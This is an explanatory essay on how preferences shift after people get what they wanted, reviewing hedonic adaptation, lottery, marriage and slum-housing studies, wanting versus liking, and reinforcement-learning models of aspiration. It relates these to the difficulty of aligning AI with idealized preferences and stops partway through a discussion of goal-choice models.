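# When getting what you want changes what you want: the evidence, and what it means for aligning AI to idealized preferences

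## What can change when someone gets what they wanted?

People's preferences change over a lifetime, and getting what they wanted is one cause. Someone may work for years towards a house, a marriage or a job, get it, and then enjoy it less than they did at first, start wanting something bigger, or wish for the life they gave up. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people feel after such successes. Philosophers have worked on the related problem of how to judge what is good for a person whose preferences depend on how things turn out. This problem has since come up in AI research, where some people propose building systems that act on what humans would want if they knew more and had thought harder.

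Traditional decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, mostly ignores all this. It assumes people have stable preferences and choose based on them, as Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023). They think preferences change in two ways. A person may learn something about the world and re-rank the options accordingly, or what they want may change fundamentally without any new fact to explain it.

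### One promotion, six possible changes

Suppose a nurse who has wanted for six years to run her ward gets the post. A year later, a friend asks whether it was worth it, and she isn't sure. Six different things could explain her uncertainty, and they matter in different ways to anyone trying to give her what she wants.

The nurse's longing may have stopped only because she now has the job. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, give the example of someone who wants to climb Mount Etna, has not yet climbed it, and stops wanting to on reaching the top. Philosophers since Plato have commonly held that nobody can desire what they already have. Lauria and Deonna call this the "death of desire" principle, and they name some philosophers who reject it. If the principle is right, the end of a want is a poor sign of regret. The nurse no longer wants to become ward manager, but she may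 still prefer being ward manager to all her other options.

The pleasure of getting what you wanted can also fade. In hedonic adaptation, the good or bad feeling that a change in circumstances brings wears off over time. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, trace the modern discussion to 1971, when the psychologists Brickman and Campbell argued that people get used to money and prestige by the same laws that govern simple sensations. Klausen and colleagues think this comparison is too narrow, and the evidence on promotions is less clear than the evidence on eyes adjusting to the dark. Otto, Dekker and colleagues (2022), in *The joy of gratifications*, used 27 years of annual interviews in which German private-sector employees rated their job satisfaction from 0 to 10. A move into management raised the rating by about a fifth of a standard deviation,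 beyond the effect of the pay rise, and a year later there was no significant effect. The later result is shaky because they had ratings the following year for only 74 of the 163 promotions inside the same firm.

Other findings differ on how long the lift lasts. IZA, a German institute for labour economics, reported that a study by David Johnston and Wang-Sheng Lee found job satisfaction back at its old level within three years of a promotion. But *From Honeymoon to Hangover*, an analysis of more than 17,000 full-time workers in Australia, found that promotion brought a lift of about 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, and that five years later the typical promoted worker was still about 0.3 points better off than they would have been without the promotion. Researchers have had similar disputes over lottery winners.

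A rising standard of "enough" can also produce the same lukewarm answer. An aspiration is the level of income, housing or achievement that a person regards as enough or aims for. Otto and colleagues explain their German result this way. People judge a job against a reference point built from past experience, which takes time to adjust. For a while after the promotion, the nurse's new job looks good compared with the old one. Once her reference point catches up, the salary that looked generous seems to be simply what ward managers earn. Klausen and colleagues cite a distinction, which they credit to Frederick and Loewenstein, between a shift in the level a person experiences as neutral and a general dulling of the response. If the nurse's feelings have merely dulled, she need not want anything new, but a higher standard may well leave her wanting the matron's job.

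She may also have made a mistake in affective forecasting, which means predicting how one will feel after a future event. This nurse had pictured herself training junior staff, but she spends her days on rotas and budgets. Otto and colleagues describe something similar among people who change employers. As these people learn more about the new job, they compare it with what they had anticipated and are unpleasantly surprised. The nurse's tastes may not have changed at all, since she may always have disliked budgets and not known how many there would be.

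Her ranking of the two jobs can also change, independently of how much she enjoys the new one. She might now prefer her old job, and take it back if the hospital offered it, while still enjoying the new one. Or she might no longer enjoy the new job at all and still not prefer the old one.

The remaining possibility is that the choice itself changes what she likes. Suppose she had two offers, the ward or a research post across town, and picked the ward. She may now like managing more because she chose it, and think worse of the research post because she turned it down. If the hospital had assigned her to the ward, she would have the same job without this extra liking for it. If choosing has this effect and she tells her friend that she is delighted, her delight is weaker evidence that she made a good decision, because the decision produced some of it.

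### Wanting, liking and judging that life is going well

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) separates wanting from liking, which people conflate in everyday talk, and uses quotation marks to distinguish two kinds of wanting. "Wanting", in quotation marks, is an urge towards a reward, produced by dopamine-related brain systems. Wanting without the marks is a considered desire, which a person can state and plan around. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward itself. The urge ordinarily strengthens the considered desire, but in addiction it can become much stronger than that desire. Berridge cites an experiment in which cocaine addicts worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over saline, at doses too low for them to feel any pleasure or arousal. In another, thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to be aware of them. They then poured and drank more of a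 fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, but their ratings of their own mood did not change.

An experiment in *Lusting while loathing* (2010) comes closer to the nurse's situation. People who had failed to win a prize would pay more for it than people who had won it, but once they got it, they were more likely to trade it away. Missing out had made them want it more and like it less. The experiment involved a prize rather than a career, but it observed a choice between alternatives, while much of the research on getting what one wanted only collects ratings.

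Life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life, is different from both wanting and liking. It also differs from affect, which is how they feel from moment to moment. Surveys measure life satisfaction and affect separately. For example, *Do all job changes increase wellbeing* (Longhi, 2023) uses overall life satisfaction as the cognitive measure and mental health as the affective one. The nurse might be tense on most working days and still judge that her life is going well.

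Klausen and colleagues distinguish the forms of adaptation that correspond to these measures. Someone can grow numb to something, or can still feel it but no longer let it affect how they judge their life. There are also finer steps in between. For example, a person may hear a background noise without noticing it, notice it without judging it annoying, or judge it annoying and never mention it. The steps also influence one another, so someone who judges that unemployment has made their life worse will probably feel worse because of that judgment.

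Another weakness of ratings is that people may just change how they use the scale. Critics of adaptation research raised this problem decades ago, and Klausen and colleagues take it up. Suppose the nurse gives her job a 7 before the promotion and again a year after it. Her satisfaction may have risen and then fallen back, or she may be more satisfied than before and now use "7" for what she would once have called a 9.

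Most studies of people who got what they wanted measure feelings or satisfaction, which are only indirect evidence of what people want now. The German ratings, for example, don't show whether any of the new managers would have gone back to their old jobs. A nurse whose score rises and then returns to 7 might be content and no longer longing for anything, might now want the matron's job, or might want her old job back. Many economists avoid ratings and treat preferences as patterns in what people choose, while Strohmaier and Messerli treat them as mental states that cause choices. A satisfaction score is not a preference on either view. To learn about preferences, researchers have to ask people how they rank the alternatives, or watch what they choose when the old option is available again.

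### Wants that hold up and wants that give way

A change in ranking is the hardest to handle for anyone trying to serve the nurse's preferences, because her ranking may depend on which job she gets. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) describes two such cases. In one, a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and would come to prefer whichever life they chose. A want for the Oxford post is then *self-supporting*, meaning that the philosopher would endorse it after getting the post, but a want for the fiddler's life would be self-supporting too.

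Bykvist's other case concerns an unmarried person who is considering marriage. Once married, this person would adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that their own falls short, and prefer to be single. If they stayed single, they would keep less exacting standards and prefer to be married. The desire to marry is *self-undermining* because satisfying it would lead the person to prefer being single.

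People in these cases don't have to be miserable. A want is a favourable attitude to something, while a preference only ranks one thing above another. Bykvist uses headaches to show that someone can prefer a thing without wanting it. He prefers not having a headache to having one, but he is only neutral about not having one. Similarly, the married person may be glad of the marriage and think well of the single life too, but rank the single life higher, which a satisfaction survey could easily miss.

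Preferences that change with age can look like preferences that change because they were satisfied. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a person who favours adventure in youth and quiet in old age. Growing older might bring about that change whatever life the person had led. Calling a want self-undermining means comparing what the same person would want after getting it and after not getting it, but a survey can observe only one of these outcomes. Yearly interviews can record a married person's doubts, but not whether that person would still wish to be married if they had stayed single. Researchers have to infer this from other people who did stay single, and hope that the two groups are otherwise alike.

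Foresight does not remove the difficulty either. The single person in Bykvist's example knows in advance how their preferences would change. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the familiar example of parenthood, where people can choose to have a child knowing that this will very probably change what they value.

### Why aim at idealized preferences?

The nurse asked for a job full of budgets because she did not know about the budgets. An AI system that simply carried out her request would have helped her make a mistake, and a system acting for many people could do the same on a large scale. Some people therefore propose that AI should serve *idealized preferences*, meaning what a person would want under better conditions, such as full information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition applies the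 idea to humanity as a whole. Idealized preferences are an appealing target in cases like the nurse's, where a few facts would have corrected the error. Bykvist's single person is a harder case because they already know how their preferences would change. They will prefer to be single if the AI helps them marry, and to be married if it helps them stay single. This raises the question of whether anyone can define idealized preferences as a target if satisfying them changes them.

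## Are people lastingly happier after getting what they wanted?

Lotteries offer a good way to test whether getting what you wanted leaves you happier for long. People who play presumably want the prize, and chance decides who wins, so researchers can use people who won little or nothing to estimate how big winners would have felt without the money.

### Lottery winners

The most famous study of lottery winners is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, whose prizes ran from $50,000 to $1 million, with 22 people who had not won and 29 people living with paralysis after an accident. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and the comparison group 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The accident victims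 averaged 2.96, which is above the middle of the scale. Everyone also rated how much pleasure they got from ordinary activities such as eating breakfast, watching television and talking with a friend. The winners scored lower than the comparison group, at 3.33 against 3.82. Brickman's team suggested that a huge stroke of luck makes small pleasures seem dull by comparison.

Many psychologists concluded from this that people quickly get used to almost anything. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, call that interpretation false. The accident victims were much less happy than the comparison group, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The study also compared only 22 lottery winners with 22 other people. If winning had raised happiness by about a fifth of a standard deviation, as promotion raised the German managers' job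 satisfaction, a study that small would have missed the effect about nine times in ten.

Brickman's team also questioned each person only once, so they did not know how happy anyone had been before. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, point out that the accident victims may have been young, active and happier than most people before they were injured. If so, their happiness had dropped more than the comparison suggests. Similarly, the lottery winners may have enjoyed everyday pleasures such as breakfast less than their neighbours did even before they won.

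Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, studied far more winners. They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared big winners with similar players who had won less or nothing. According to Stockholm University, the survey included 3,334 people, of whom just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly $230,000). The big winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading more than a decade after the win. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction.

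The winners' satisfaction with their personal finances rose strongly, but their satisfaction with their health and with their friends and family did not change. Most still had a significant part of the money ten years later, and many had cut their working hours, so most were still benefiting from the win when they rated their satisfaction.

The Swedish team surveyed everyone in autumn 2016, so their evidence on fading comes from comparing people who had won at different times. They have no ratings from the first five years after a win, when any early excitement would have worn off. *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2020) covers some of that period, using an Australian panel survey of the same people every year. Among people who reported a major financial gain, such as a lottery win or an inheritance, mood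 and energy were back to normal within two years, but life satisfaction was still raised.

### Cash for people who have little

A windfall might improve well-being more for someone who cannot pay the rent. Seven studies of cash programmes in poorer countries all reported better mental health and psychological well-being, according to *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income* (2024). In one programme, run by the charity GiveDirectly, recipients were less stressed and had fewer symptoms of depression than a control group. A meta-analysis, *Do cash transfers alleviate common mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries?* (2023), found small improvements in depression and anxiety, with some indication that they may not last after a programme ends.

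*Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* (2025) cites another meta-analysis, by McGuire and colleagues, in which the benefits shrank over time after the payments stopped. Although the results it describes were generally good, monthly payments in Ecuador worth a tenth of household income did nothing for the mental health of mothers in the poorest families, or made it slightly worse.

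These families lost the money again when the programme ended, so the decline in their well-being afterwards shouldn't be counted as hedonic adaptation. To show adaptation, a trial would have to find well-being falling while the payments continued. The Swedish winners are a better test of adaptation because they still had much of their prize.

### Marriage, job loss, bereavement and disability

Researchers can't randomly assign people to marry or become disabled, so they interview thousands of people every year and wait for these things to happen to some of them. Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of interviews with more than 24,000 people in Germany, who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. During that time, 1,761 of them got married and stayed married. Satisfaction was already rising in the year before the wedding, so the researchers took each person's baseline from earlier years.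 In the years around the wedding, people were about 0.23 points above their baseline. After the second year of marriage, they had on average returned to it.

Few people who married followed the average closely. Someone who began with average satisfaction would have moved from the 45th percentile to the 75th if their long-term change was one standard deviation better than the mean, and to the 23rd if it was one standard deviation worse. Other events in those years must explain some of this spread. Still, the people who gained most around the wedding tended to remain above their baseline years later, and those who had been least satisfied when single gained most.

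Couples who stayed together had also been about 0.28 points more satisfied than the average German before they married, a larger difference than the lift from the wedding itself. Comparing married with single people would therefore overstate how much marriage raises satisfaction. In an interview with Stockholm University, the Swedish lottery researchers estimate that a single person would have to win several million kronor to become as happy as a married one, but they caution that this gap may only reflect differences between the people who marry and those who don't.

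A before-and-after comparison can also hide a lasting benefit. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas, who matched people who married with similar people who stayed single. The married people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction, as in the German study, but over the same years the single people fell below theirs, as people tend to at that age. On this evidence, marriage left people lastingly more satisfied than they would have been if they had stayed single. The earlier studies missed this benefit because they had no control group.

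Findings on other events are less consistent. The table compares Luhmann and Intelisano's summary of the panel research with the results of Kettlewell and colleagues, who followed people in Australia for up to four years after each event.

| Event | Summary of panel research (2018) | Australian panel (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Back to the earlier level within a few years | Higher life satisfaction for a time, no overall effect on mood |
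| Birth of a child | Back to the earlier level within a few years | Higher life satisfaction for a time, no overall effect on mood |
| Divorce or separation | Recovery within a few years | No adaptation |
| Death of a partner | Recovery, but slower than after divorce | A large fall that shrank within about two years |
| Losing a job | A more lasting fall after unemployment | Little or no separate effect of being fired or made redundant |
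| Disability or serious illness | A more lasting fall | No adaptation |

The two columns on job loss probably describe different situations. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) separated being laid off from being unemployed. They found that Germans adapted to a layoff, but found little evidence that men adapted to unemployment. Many people who lose a job soon find another, but the problem continues for those who stay unemployed. The disagreement about divorce is harder to explain, because Clark and colleagues also found that people adapt to it.

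People recover from bereavement more fully than they might expect. Lucas later combined German and British panels and found that people mostly adapt to losing a spouse, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*.

After a disabling injury, people's feelings may improve long before their judgement of their life does. Lucas and colleagues describe a 1982 study by Silver, who followed people for eight weeks after a spinal-cord injury. One week after the accident, their negative emotions were stronger than their positive ones, but by the eighth week their positive emotions were stronger. Nobody knows whether they ever became as happy as they were before the injury.

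Some of this recovery may involve a change in what people want. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, give the example of someone who loses the use of their legs and takes up Scrabble in place of tennis. As their interests change, being unable to walk bothers them less. A survey would show that their satisfaction had recovered, but not that their interests had changed.

### Why "people return to a set point" is too strong

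In 1971, Brickman and Campbell proposed the hedonic treadmill, the theory that people judge each experience against a neutral level built up from their past, and that good experiences raise that level. They concluded that the happiest adults are those who had a moderately unhappy childhood, since their neutral level would be low.

Frederick and Loewenstein set out a common mathematical version of this idea. Each day the neutral level moves part of the way towards the previous day's experience:

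today's neutral level = *a* × yesterday's experience + (1 − *a*) × yesterday's neutral level

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of adaptation. In the simplest version, how a person feels is today's experience minus today's neutral level. Suppose an encyclopedia seller has always sold three sets a day, and *a* is 0.5. Frederick and Loewenstein's numbers for one week are:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
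|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets sold | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Selling five sets feels good on Tuesday but slightly bad on Friday, because selling twelve on Wednesday raised the seller's neutral level. If sales stay at five, the feeling gradually returns to neutral. The same would happen after any steady improvement, as the hedonic treadmill predicts.

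But this follows only because, in the formula, every experience is good or bad purely by comparison. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that some things, such as pizza, are pleasant even when they are no better than usual. To allow for this, they add a constant to the formula, which is positive for things that are good in themselves. With that constant, people still adapt to an improvement but may keep some of the benefit, so evidence that a pleasure fades doesn't prove that it will disappear.

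Lykken and Tellegen proposed a genetic basis for the idea in 1996. From a study of twins, they estimated that 80% of the variation in the stable part of well-being was heritable, and suggested that "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller". But their estimate applied only to the stable part, and a good deal of well-being is not stable. Luhmann and Intelisano cite a meta-analysis in which stable influences accounted for 52% of the variation in life satisfaction and 42% of the variation in affect, compared with 83% for personality. Identical twins also differ in how happy they are. Genes may be better thought of as setting a range, within which circumstances can keep a person near the top or the bottom.

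In long-running panels, most people's life satisfaction is stable over the years, but Luhmann and Intelisano report that about 20% of people have large and lasting rises or falls. Researchers have revised the theory in response. Diener and colleagues proposed in 2006 that most people's set points are above neutral, that they differ between people and between kinds of well-being, and that they can move. Bruce Headey, who had helped develop an earlier version of the theory, came to think that people could lastingly change their satisfaction through choices such as whom they live with and how they balance work and leisure.

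Robert Cummins, by contrast, still holds that automatic processes keep well-being within a narrow range. Luhmann and Intelisano think he and Headey may both be right, because Headey's data are about life satisfaction and Cummins's theory is about mood. A set point is more plausible for day-to-day mood than for how people judge their lives.

### Satisfaction that lasts while feelings fade

The Swedish and Australian results on money fit this division, and so does much other research. In *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) combined 188 publications that followed 65,911 people through family events and changes at work. They found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on life satisfaction than on affect. Whether people usually regard an event as desirable did not explain its effects. After the birth of a child, satisfaction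 and affect moved in different directions. Buecker (2023), citing the same meta-analysis, adds that effects on people's judgements of their lives tend to last longer than effects on affect.

Kettlewell and colleagues compared life satisfaction and affect (how good or bad people feel) in the same people. Marriage, retirement and the birth of a child all raised life satisfaction but didn't change affect overall. Promotion had little if any effect of its own on either measure. The researchers conclude that people who hope for happiness from positive events are generally mistaken. That is fair if happiness means feeling good, but several of these events did leave people more satisfied with their lives.

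The evidence that feelings fade is weaker than the evidence that satisfaction lasts, because surveys are bad at measuring feelings. The Australian measure of affect combines nine questions about mood and energy, asked once a year. It could easily miss a pleasant hour with a new baby, or several bad nights. The Swedish survey asked people "All in all, how happy would you say you are?" People could take this as a request to sum up their lives as much as to report a feeling, but Lindqvist thinks they answer mostly from how they feel at the moment, and that satisfaction is more about having what you think you can demand of life. To measure affect well, researchers would have to ask people how they feel many times a day, which they can't easily do with thousands of people over decades.

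These two measures lead to different judgments about whether a person is better off. Suppose an adviser, human or AI, is helping someone choose between a large sum of money and a treatment that would reliably lift their mood. An adviser who looks only at how the person will feel in two years would give the money little weight, while one who looks at life satisfaction might well recommend the money. More data on lottery winners would not settle which adviser is right, because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

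None of these surveys asked people whether they would choose the same outcome again, but the Swedish winners' behavior offers indirect evidence. Most kept a significant part of their money for at least ten years, and many chose to work less. This suggests they still wanted to be rich, even though being rich had done little for their mood.

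## Do people want more, or something else, once they have it?

Researchers have directly studied what people want much less often than how satisfied they are, and mostly for money and housing. People with more money usually need a higher income before they call it good, but people who got a better house don't clearly want more than they did before. In experiments with small prizes, missing out on something can also change how much people want it and how much they like it.

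### What people call a good income

In the early 1970s the economist Bernard van Praag began asking people what they would call a good income. *The Connexion Between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (van Praag, 2004) analyses answers to a German version of the question, in which each person fills in six monthly amounts for their own household, from "a very low income" through "a just sufficient income" to "a very good income".

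People with higher incomes name higher amounts. Among 3,962 West German workers in 1997, those with 10% more household income than others in households of the same size named amounts about 5% higher. Van Praag calls this *preference drift*.

The same figures show how much of a raise the rising standard cancels. Van Praag averages the logarithms of a person's six answers to get a single standard, μ. (With logarithms, equal percentage changes count equally.) He then estimates how the standard depends on the person's circumstances:

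μ = *α* × ln(income) + *β* × ln(family size) + a constant

How good an income seems depends on how far it is above the standard, measured as ln(income) − μ. Just after a raise, the standard has not moved, so the whole raise counts. Later the standard rises by *α* times the raise, leaving only 1 − *α* of the improvement. In the German data *α* was 0.53, so slightly more than half of the improvement disappears. Van Praag puts the usual value of *α* at roughly 0.6.

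Suppose a family's income goes from 3,000 to 3,600 marks a month, a rise of 20%. Its standard for judging income rises by about 10%, so it then judges 3,600 marks about as favourably as it would have judged 3,270 marks before the raise.

Brickman and Campbell thought that adaptation was probably complete. According to van Praag, Richard Easterlin, an economist known for arguing that growth does not make nations happier, thought so too. If they were right, *α* would be 1, and no raise would leave anyone more satisfied in the long run. Van Praag did not find this in his data. With an *α* of 0.5 or 0.6, richer people have higher standards, but their incomes are also further above those standards, which fits the lasting satisfaction of the Swedish lottery winners.

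The drift was stronger at the top of the scale. For each extra 1% of income, people raised the amount they called very low by 0.47% and the amount they called very good by 0.57%. Family size, by contrast, mattered about three times as much for the very low amount as for the very good one. Van Praag takes family size to reflect real needs and a person's own income to reflect a psychological comparison. On this reading, the richer people get, the more their idea of a good income depends on what they are used to.

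People seem to answer the question seriously. Van Praag used it to work out how much more money a household needs to stay equally satisfied if it doubles in size. His estimate was about 20%, close to the 23 to 25% he got by asking people how satisfied they were with their income.

A more serious weakness is that the German figures compare different people in the same year, not the same people before and after a raise. People with higher standards for a good income may look harder for well-paid jobs, in which case some of the apparent drift existed before they earned more. Calling an income good is also different from wanting it. A worker on 3,600 marks might call 6,000 very good but not want to do what it would take to earn it.

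### A lottery for houses

A lottery removes the first of these problems, because chance determines who ends up with more. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) studied one run by TECHO, a charity that builds basic houses for families in the poorest slums of Latin America. Many of these families had dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. A TECHO house has 18 square metres of raised floor, insulated walls and a tin roof, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth.

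The study covered 2,373 households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO offered a house to 57% of the families, chosen at random within each settlement. About 15% of those families could not afford their share of the cost and went without. The results still include them in the group with houses, so the effect on families who moved in was probably somewhat larger.

TECHO could not build everywhere at once, so when the researchers returned, families in 29 settlements had been in their houses for 24 months on average, and those in the other 45 for 16 months. In the 16-month settlements, about 73% of the families offered a house were satisfied with their quality of life, compared with 53% of those who lost the lottery. In the 24-month settlements, the gap was 8 points instead of 20, which was 60% smaller but still statistically significant. Satisfaction with the walls,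 the roof and the shelter from rain also rose sharply at first, and about half of that gain had disappeared in the 24-month settlements, even though the houses had hardly deteriorated.

This counts against Frederick and Loewenstein's suggestion that people do not adapt to improvements in basic necessities. But TECHO did not randomize which settlements got houses first. It built in the order in which its volunteers finished listing the eligible families, and the researchers have to assume that this order was unrelated to how people would adapt. They support the assumption by showing that the two sets of settlements were alike beforehand in income, schooling and satisfaction. Many answers were also missing in El Salvador, where the researchers counted 84 families without houses as satisfied even though they had not answered. Leaving those families out makes both the gain and the later decline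 larger, but hardly changes the share of the gain that faded.

In the journal version of the paper, Galiani and colleagues (2018) predict that the whole gain would be gone after 28 months. This is an extrapolation, since even the settlements with the longest exposure averaged only about 27 months. The survey also asked about the family's quality of life "in that house", which is narrower than life satisfaction.

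*Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018) reports whether the families then wanted an even better house. The same households chose between staying as they were, staying in the slum with better housing and their own land, moving to another slum, and moving out to better housing on their own land. In the urban slums, 13% of the families later offered a house had wanted to improve their housing before the lottery. Afterwards, 16% wanted better housing in the same slum, though the measure was slightly different. The share was about the same at 24 months as at 16.

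The families' satisfaction faded without any visible increase in their wish to upgrade. If a rising standard caused the fading, this measure did not detect it as a new want. But the measure is crude, because a mother who used to want a dry floor and now wants a kitchen counts as wanting an upgrade both times. Nearly all the households that wanted improvements at the start said they could not pay for them, and people this poor may not name a want they have no prospect of meeting.

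The neighbours who lost the lottery changed more. After 16 months, those in urban slums were 56% more likely than the winners to want better housing where they lived. Eight months later this difference had disappeared, even though the losers had not improved their houses and their incomes and savings had not grown. The wish faded much more among the poorer half. In rural slums, where a new house was further beyond what most people had, no such difference appeared. Galiani and colleagues conclude that people gave up wanting what they could not afford. Philosophers call a preference shaped by what is available an *adaptive preference*.

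We can't be sure that the new houses caused the neighbours' wish, because the study had no slums without new houses for comparison. The neighbours were also 23% less likely than the winners to want to move out of the slum to better housing, so some of the difference may have been about where to live. If the researchers are right, though, a want can disappear either because it is met or because it comes to look hopeless, and researchers can't tell which happened from a survey that records only the want.

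### Missing out on a prize

In the main experiment in *Lusting while loathing*, by Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv, participants solved puzzles to win a gift that would supposedly go to the top quarter. The researchers actually chose the winners at random, as Rigoglioso (2009) describes in an account for Stanford's business school. Those who lost then said how much they would pay for the gift in a shop. After a second round of tasks, the researchers told all of them that they had won it and could swap it for something else of equal value.

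The people who had lost at first offered 43% more for the gift than the others, yet only 22% of them kept it, according to a summary of an article by Khan on MarketingProfs, a marketing website. In a second experiment, people who had missed out on a reward they expected were more likely to choose something similar to it, but rated that thing worse. The gap between wanting and liking was largest in people who tend to feel emotions less intensely. Litt suggests that more emotional people decide they don't want the gift after all.

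The experiment doesn't show that getting the gift changed anyone's ranking, although the result looks like a self-undermining want, like the wish to marry in Bykvist's example. Nobody offered the swap to people who had just lost, and they might already have preferred the other item. People who won the first time were more likely to keep the gift, so the earlier refusal seems to have made the others less likely to keep it.

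In *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018) asked 28 participants to rate how much they wanted and liked everyday items, such as a game of pick-up sticks. The participants then played to win the items, won half of them, and rated them all again. After winning an item, they wanted it less but liked it just as much. After losing one, they liked it less but wanted it just as much.

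The results for items people won fit the "death of desire" principle well. The results for items they lost agree only partly with the Stanford experiment, since liking fell but wanting did not rise. This may be because losing a game in a brain-scanning study disappoints people less than hearing that they just missed a prize. *Love Denied*, a set of four studies of consumers who were suddenly refused something they cared about, found, like the Stanford experiment, that people wanted the thing more and liked it less. When people thought they had been treated fairly, their liking later recovered, but they went on wanting the thing more.

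### Why the pull of a goal fades

The nurse who found out about the budgets learned something about her job, and she might never have wanted the post if she had known it six years earlier. Most explanations of why wants change after people get what they wanted do not involve this kind of discovery, so it matters which explanation applies.

*Satiation* means wanting less of something after having enough of it. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, cites a 1981 study in which people found a food less pleasant, and ate less of it, after eating it repeatedly. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that reinforcement theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that each reward should strengthen the behaviour that led to it. A person who refuses a third bowl of soup hasn't learned anything about how good soup is or raised their standard for it, and by the next evening they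 may want it as much as ever.

A *shifting reference point* lasts longer. A family that has got used to 3,600 marks hasn't necessarily discovered anything wrong with living on 3,000. Some of the change may still come from learning, because people with more money find out what it can buy, and van Praag's question can't separate learning from a shift in reference point. To the extent that people are only comparing, though, their standard has moved without the income turning out to be different from what they believed.

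Standards can also fall. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* describes a mathematical model of someone choosing between a dull, repetitive job and a demanding one. In the model, a person who readily changes their goals stays in the dull job and comes to aim for less, while one who doesn't takes the demanding job and puts up with the stress. The slum-dwellers who stopped wanting a better house may have lowered their goals in a similar way, although the model was not built to explain them.

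The brain separates "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Anything that stimulates the dopamine systems behind Berridge's "wanting" can strengthen the urge for a reward without making it more enjoyable. *Irrational wanting and sub-rational liking* (Winkielman and Berridge, 2003) calls such wanting irrational. A person may learn that a drug no longer gives them pleasure and still crave it.

The brain scans by Weber and colleagues give some support to separating wanting from liking. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much people wanted an item, and activity in another part tracked how much they liked it. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in reward, tracked whichever of the two they were judging. But the study relied on people's own reports of wanting, which are closer to a considered desire than to Berridge's urge. Their ratings of wanting and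 liking were also strongly correlated.

#### Models from reinforcement learning

Satiation, reference points and urges don't explain why evolution would produce creatures that are so hard to satisfy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an answer using reinforcement learning, in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They gave their agents a "subjective" reward with three parts:

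subjective reward = *w*₁ × *r* + *w*₂ × (*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃ × (*r* − *ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward the task actually pays, *Q* is what the agent already expects from the action, *ρ* is an aspiration level that the designer sets, and the weights *w* decide how much each part counts. Suppose all three weights are 1, an action pays 10 and the aspiration level is 12. The first time, the agent expects nothing, so its subjective reward is 10 + 10 − 2 = 18. Once it has come to expect 10, the same action brings only 10 + 0 − 2 = 8. (In the full model *Q* also includes later rewards, which this example leaves out.)

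The researchers tried many combinations of weights to find those that earned the most actual reward. Agents that compared their rewards with expectations and aspirations learned faster and did better in a wide range of environments than agents that responded only to *r*. An agent that falls short of its aspiration is pushed to try something new, while a contented agent might settle too early. If happiness is the subjective reward, as Dubey and colleagues assume, the agents that made these comparisons were also less happy. When the aspiration level was too high, or when many options had nearly equal value, they lost their advantage but stayed dissatisfied.

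This shows that restlessness can help an agent learn, but not that human restlessness evolved for that reason. It also shows the difference between learning and a change in standards. When *Q* rises, the agent has learned how much reward an action brings. Raising the aspiration level *ρ*, which is only a standard, would make the agent less satisfied without teaching it anything about the world.

Gershman's model is about how an agent chooses its goals. An agent that simply maximised reward would keep going back to the nearest goal it could reach, like someone who solves a maze and then stands at the exit for ever. Gershman's agent looks for goals that will turn out better than it expects:

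pull of a goal = *V* − *V̂*

*V* is the reward that pursuing the goal will actually bring, with later rewards counting for less, and *V̂* is the agent's current estimate of it. If the goal is worth 10 and the agent expects 4, the pull toward it is 10 − 4 = 6. As the agent learns how to reach the goal, its estimate rises to 10 and the pull falls to zero, so the agent moves on to another goal.

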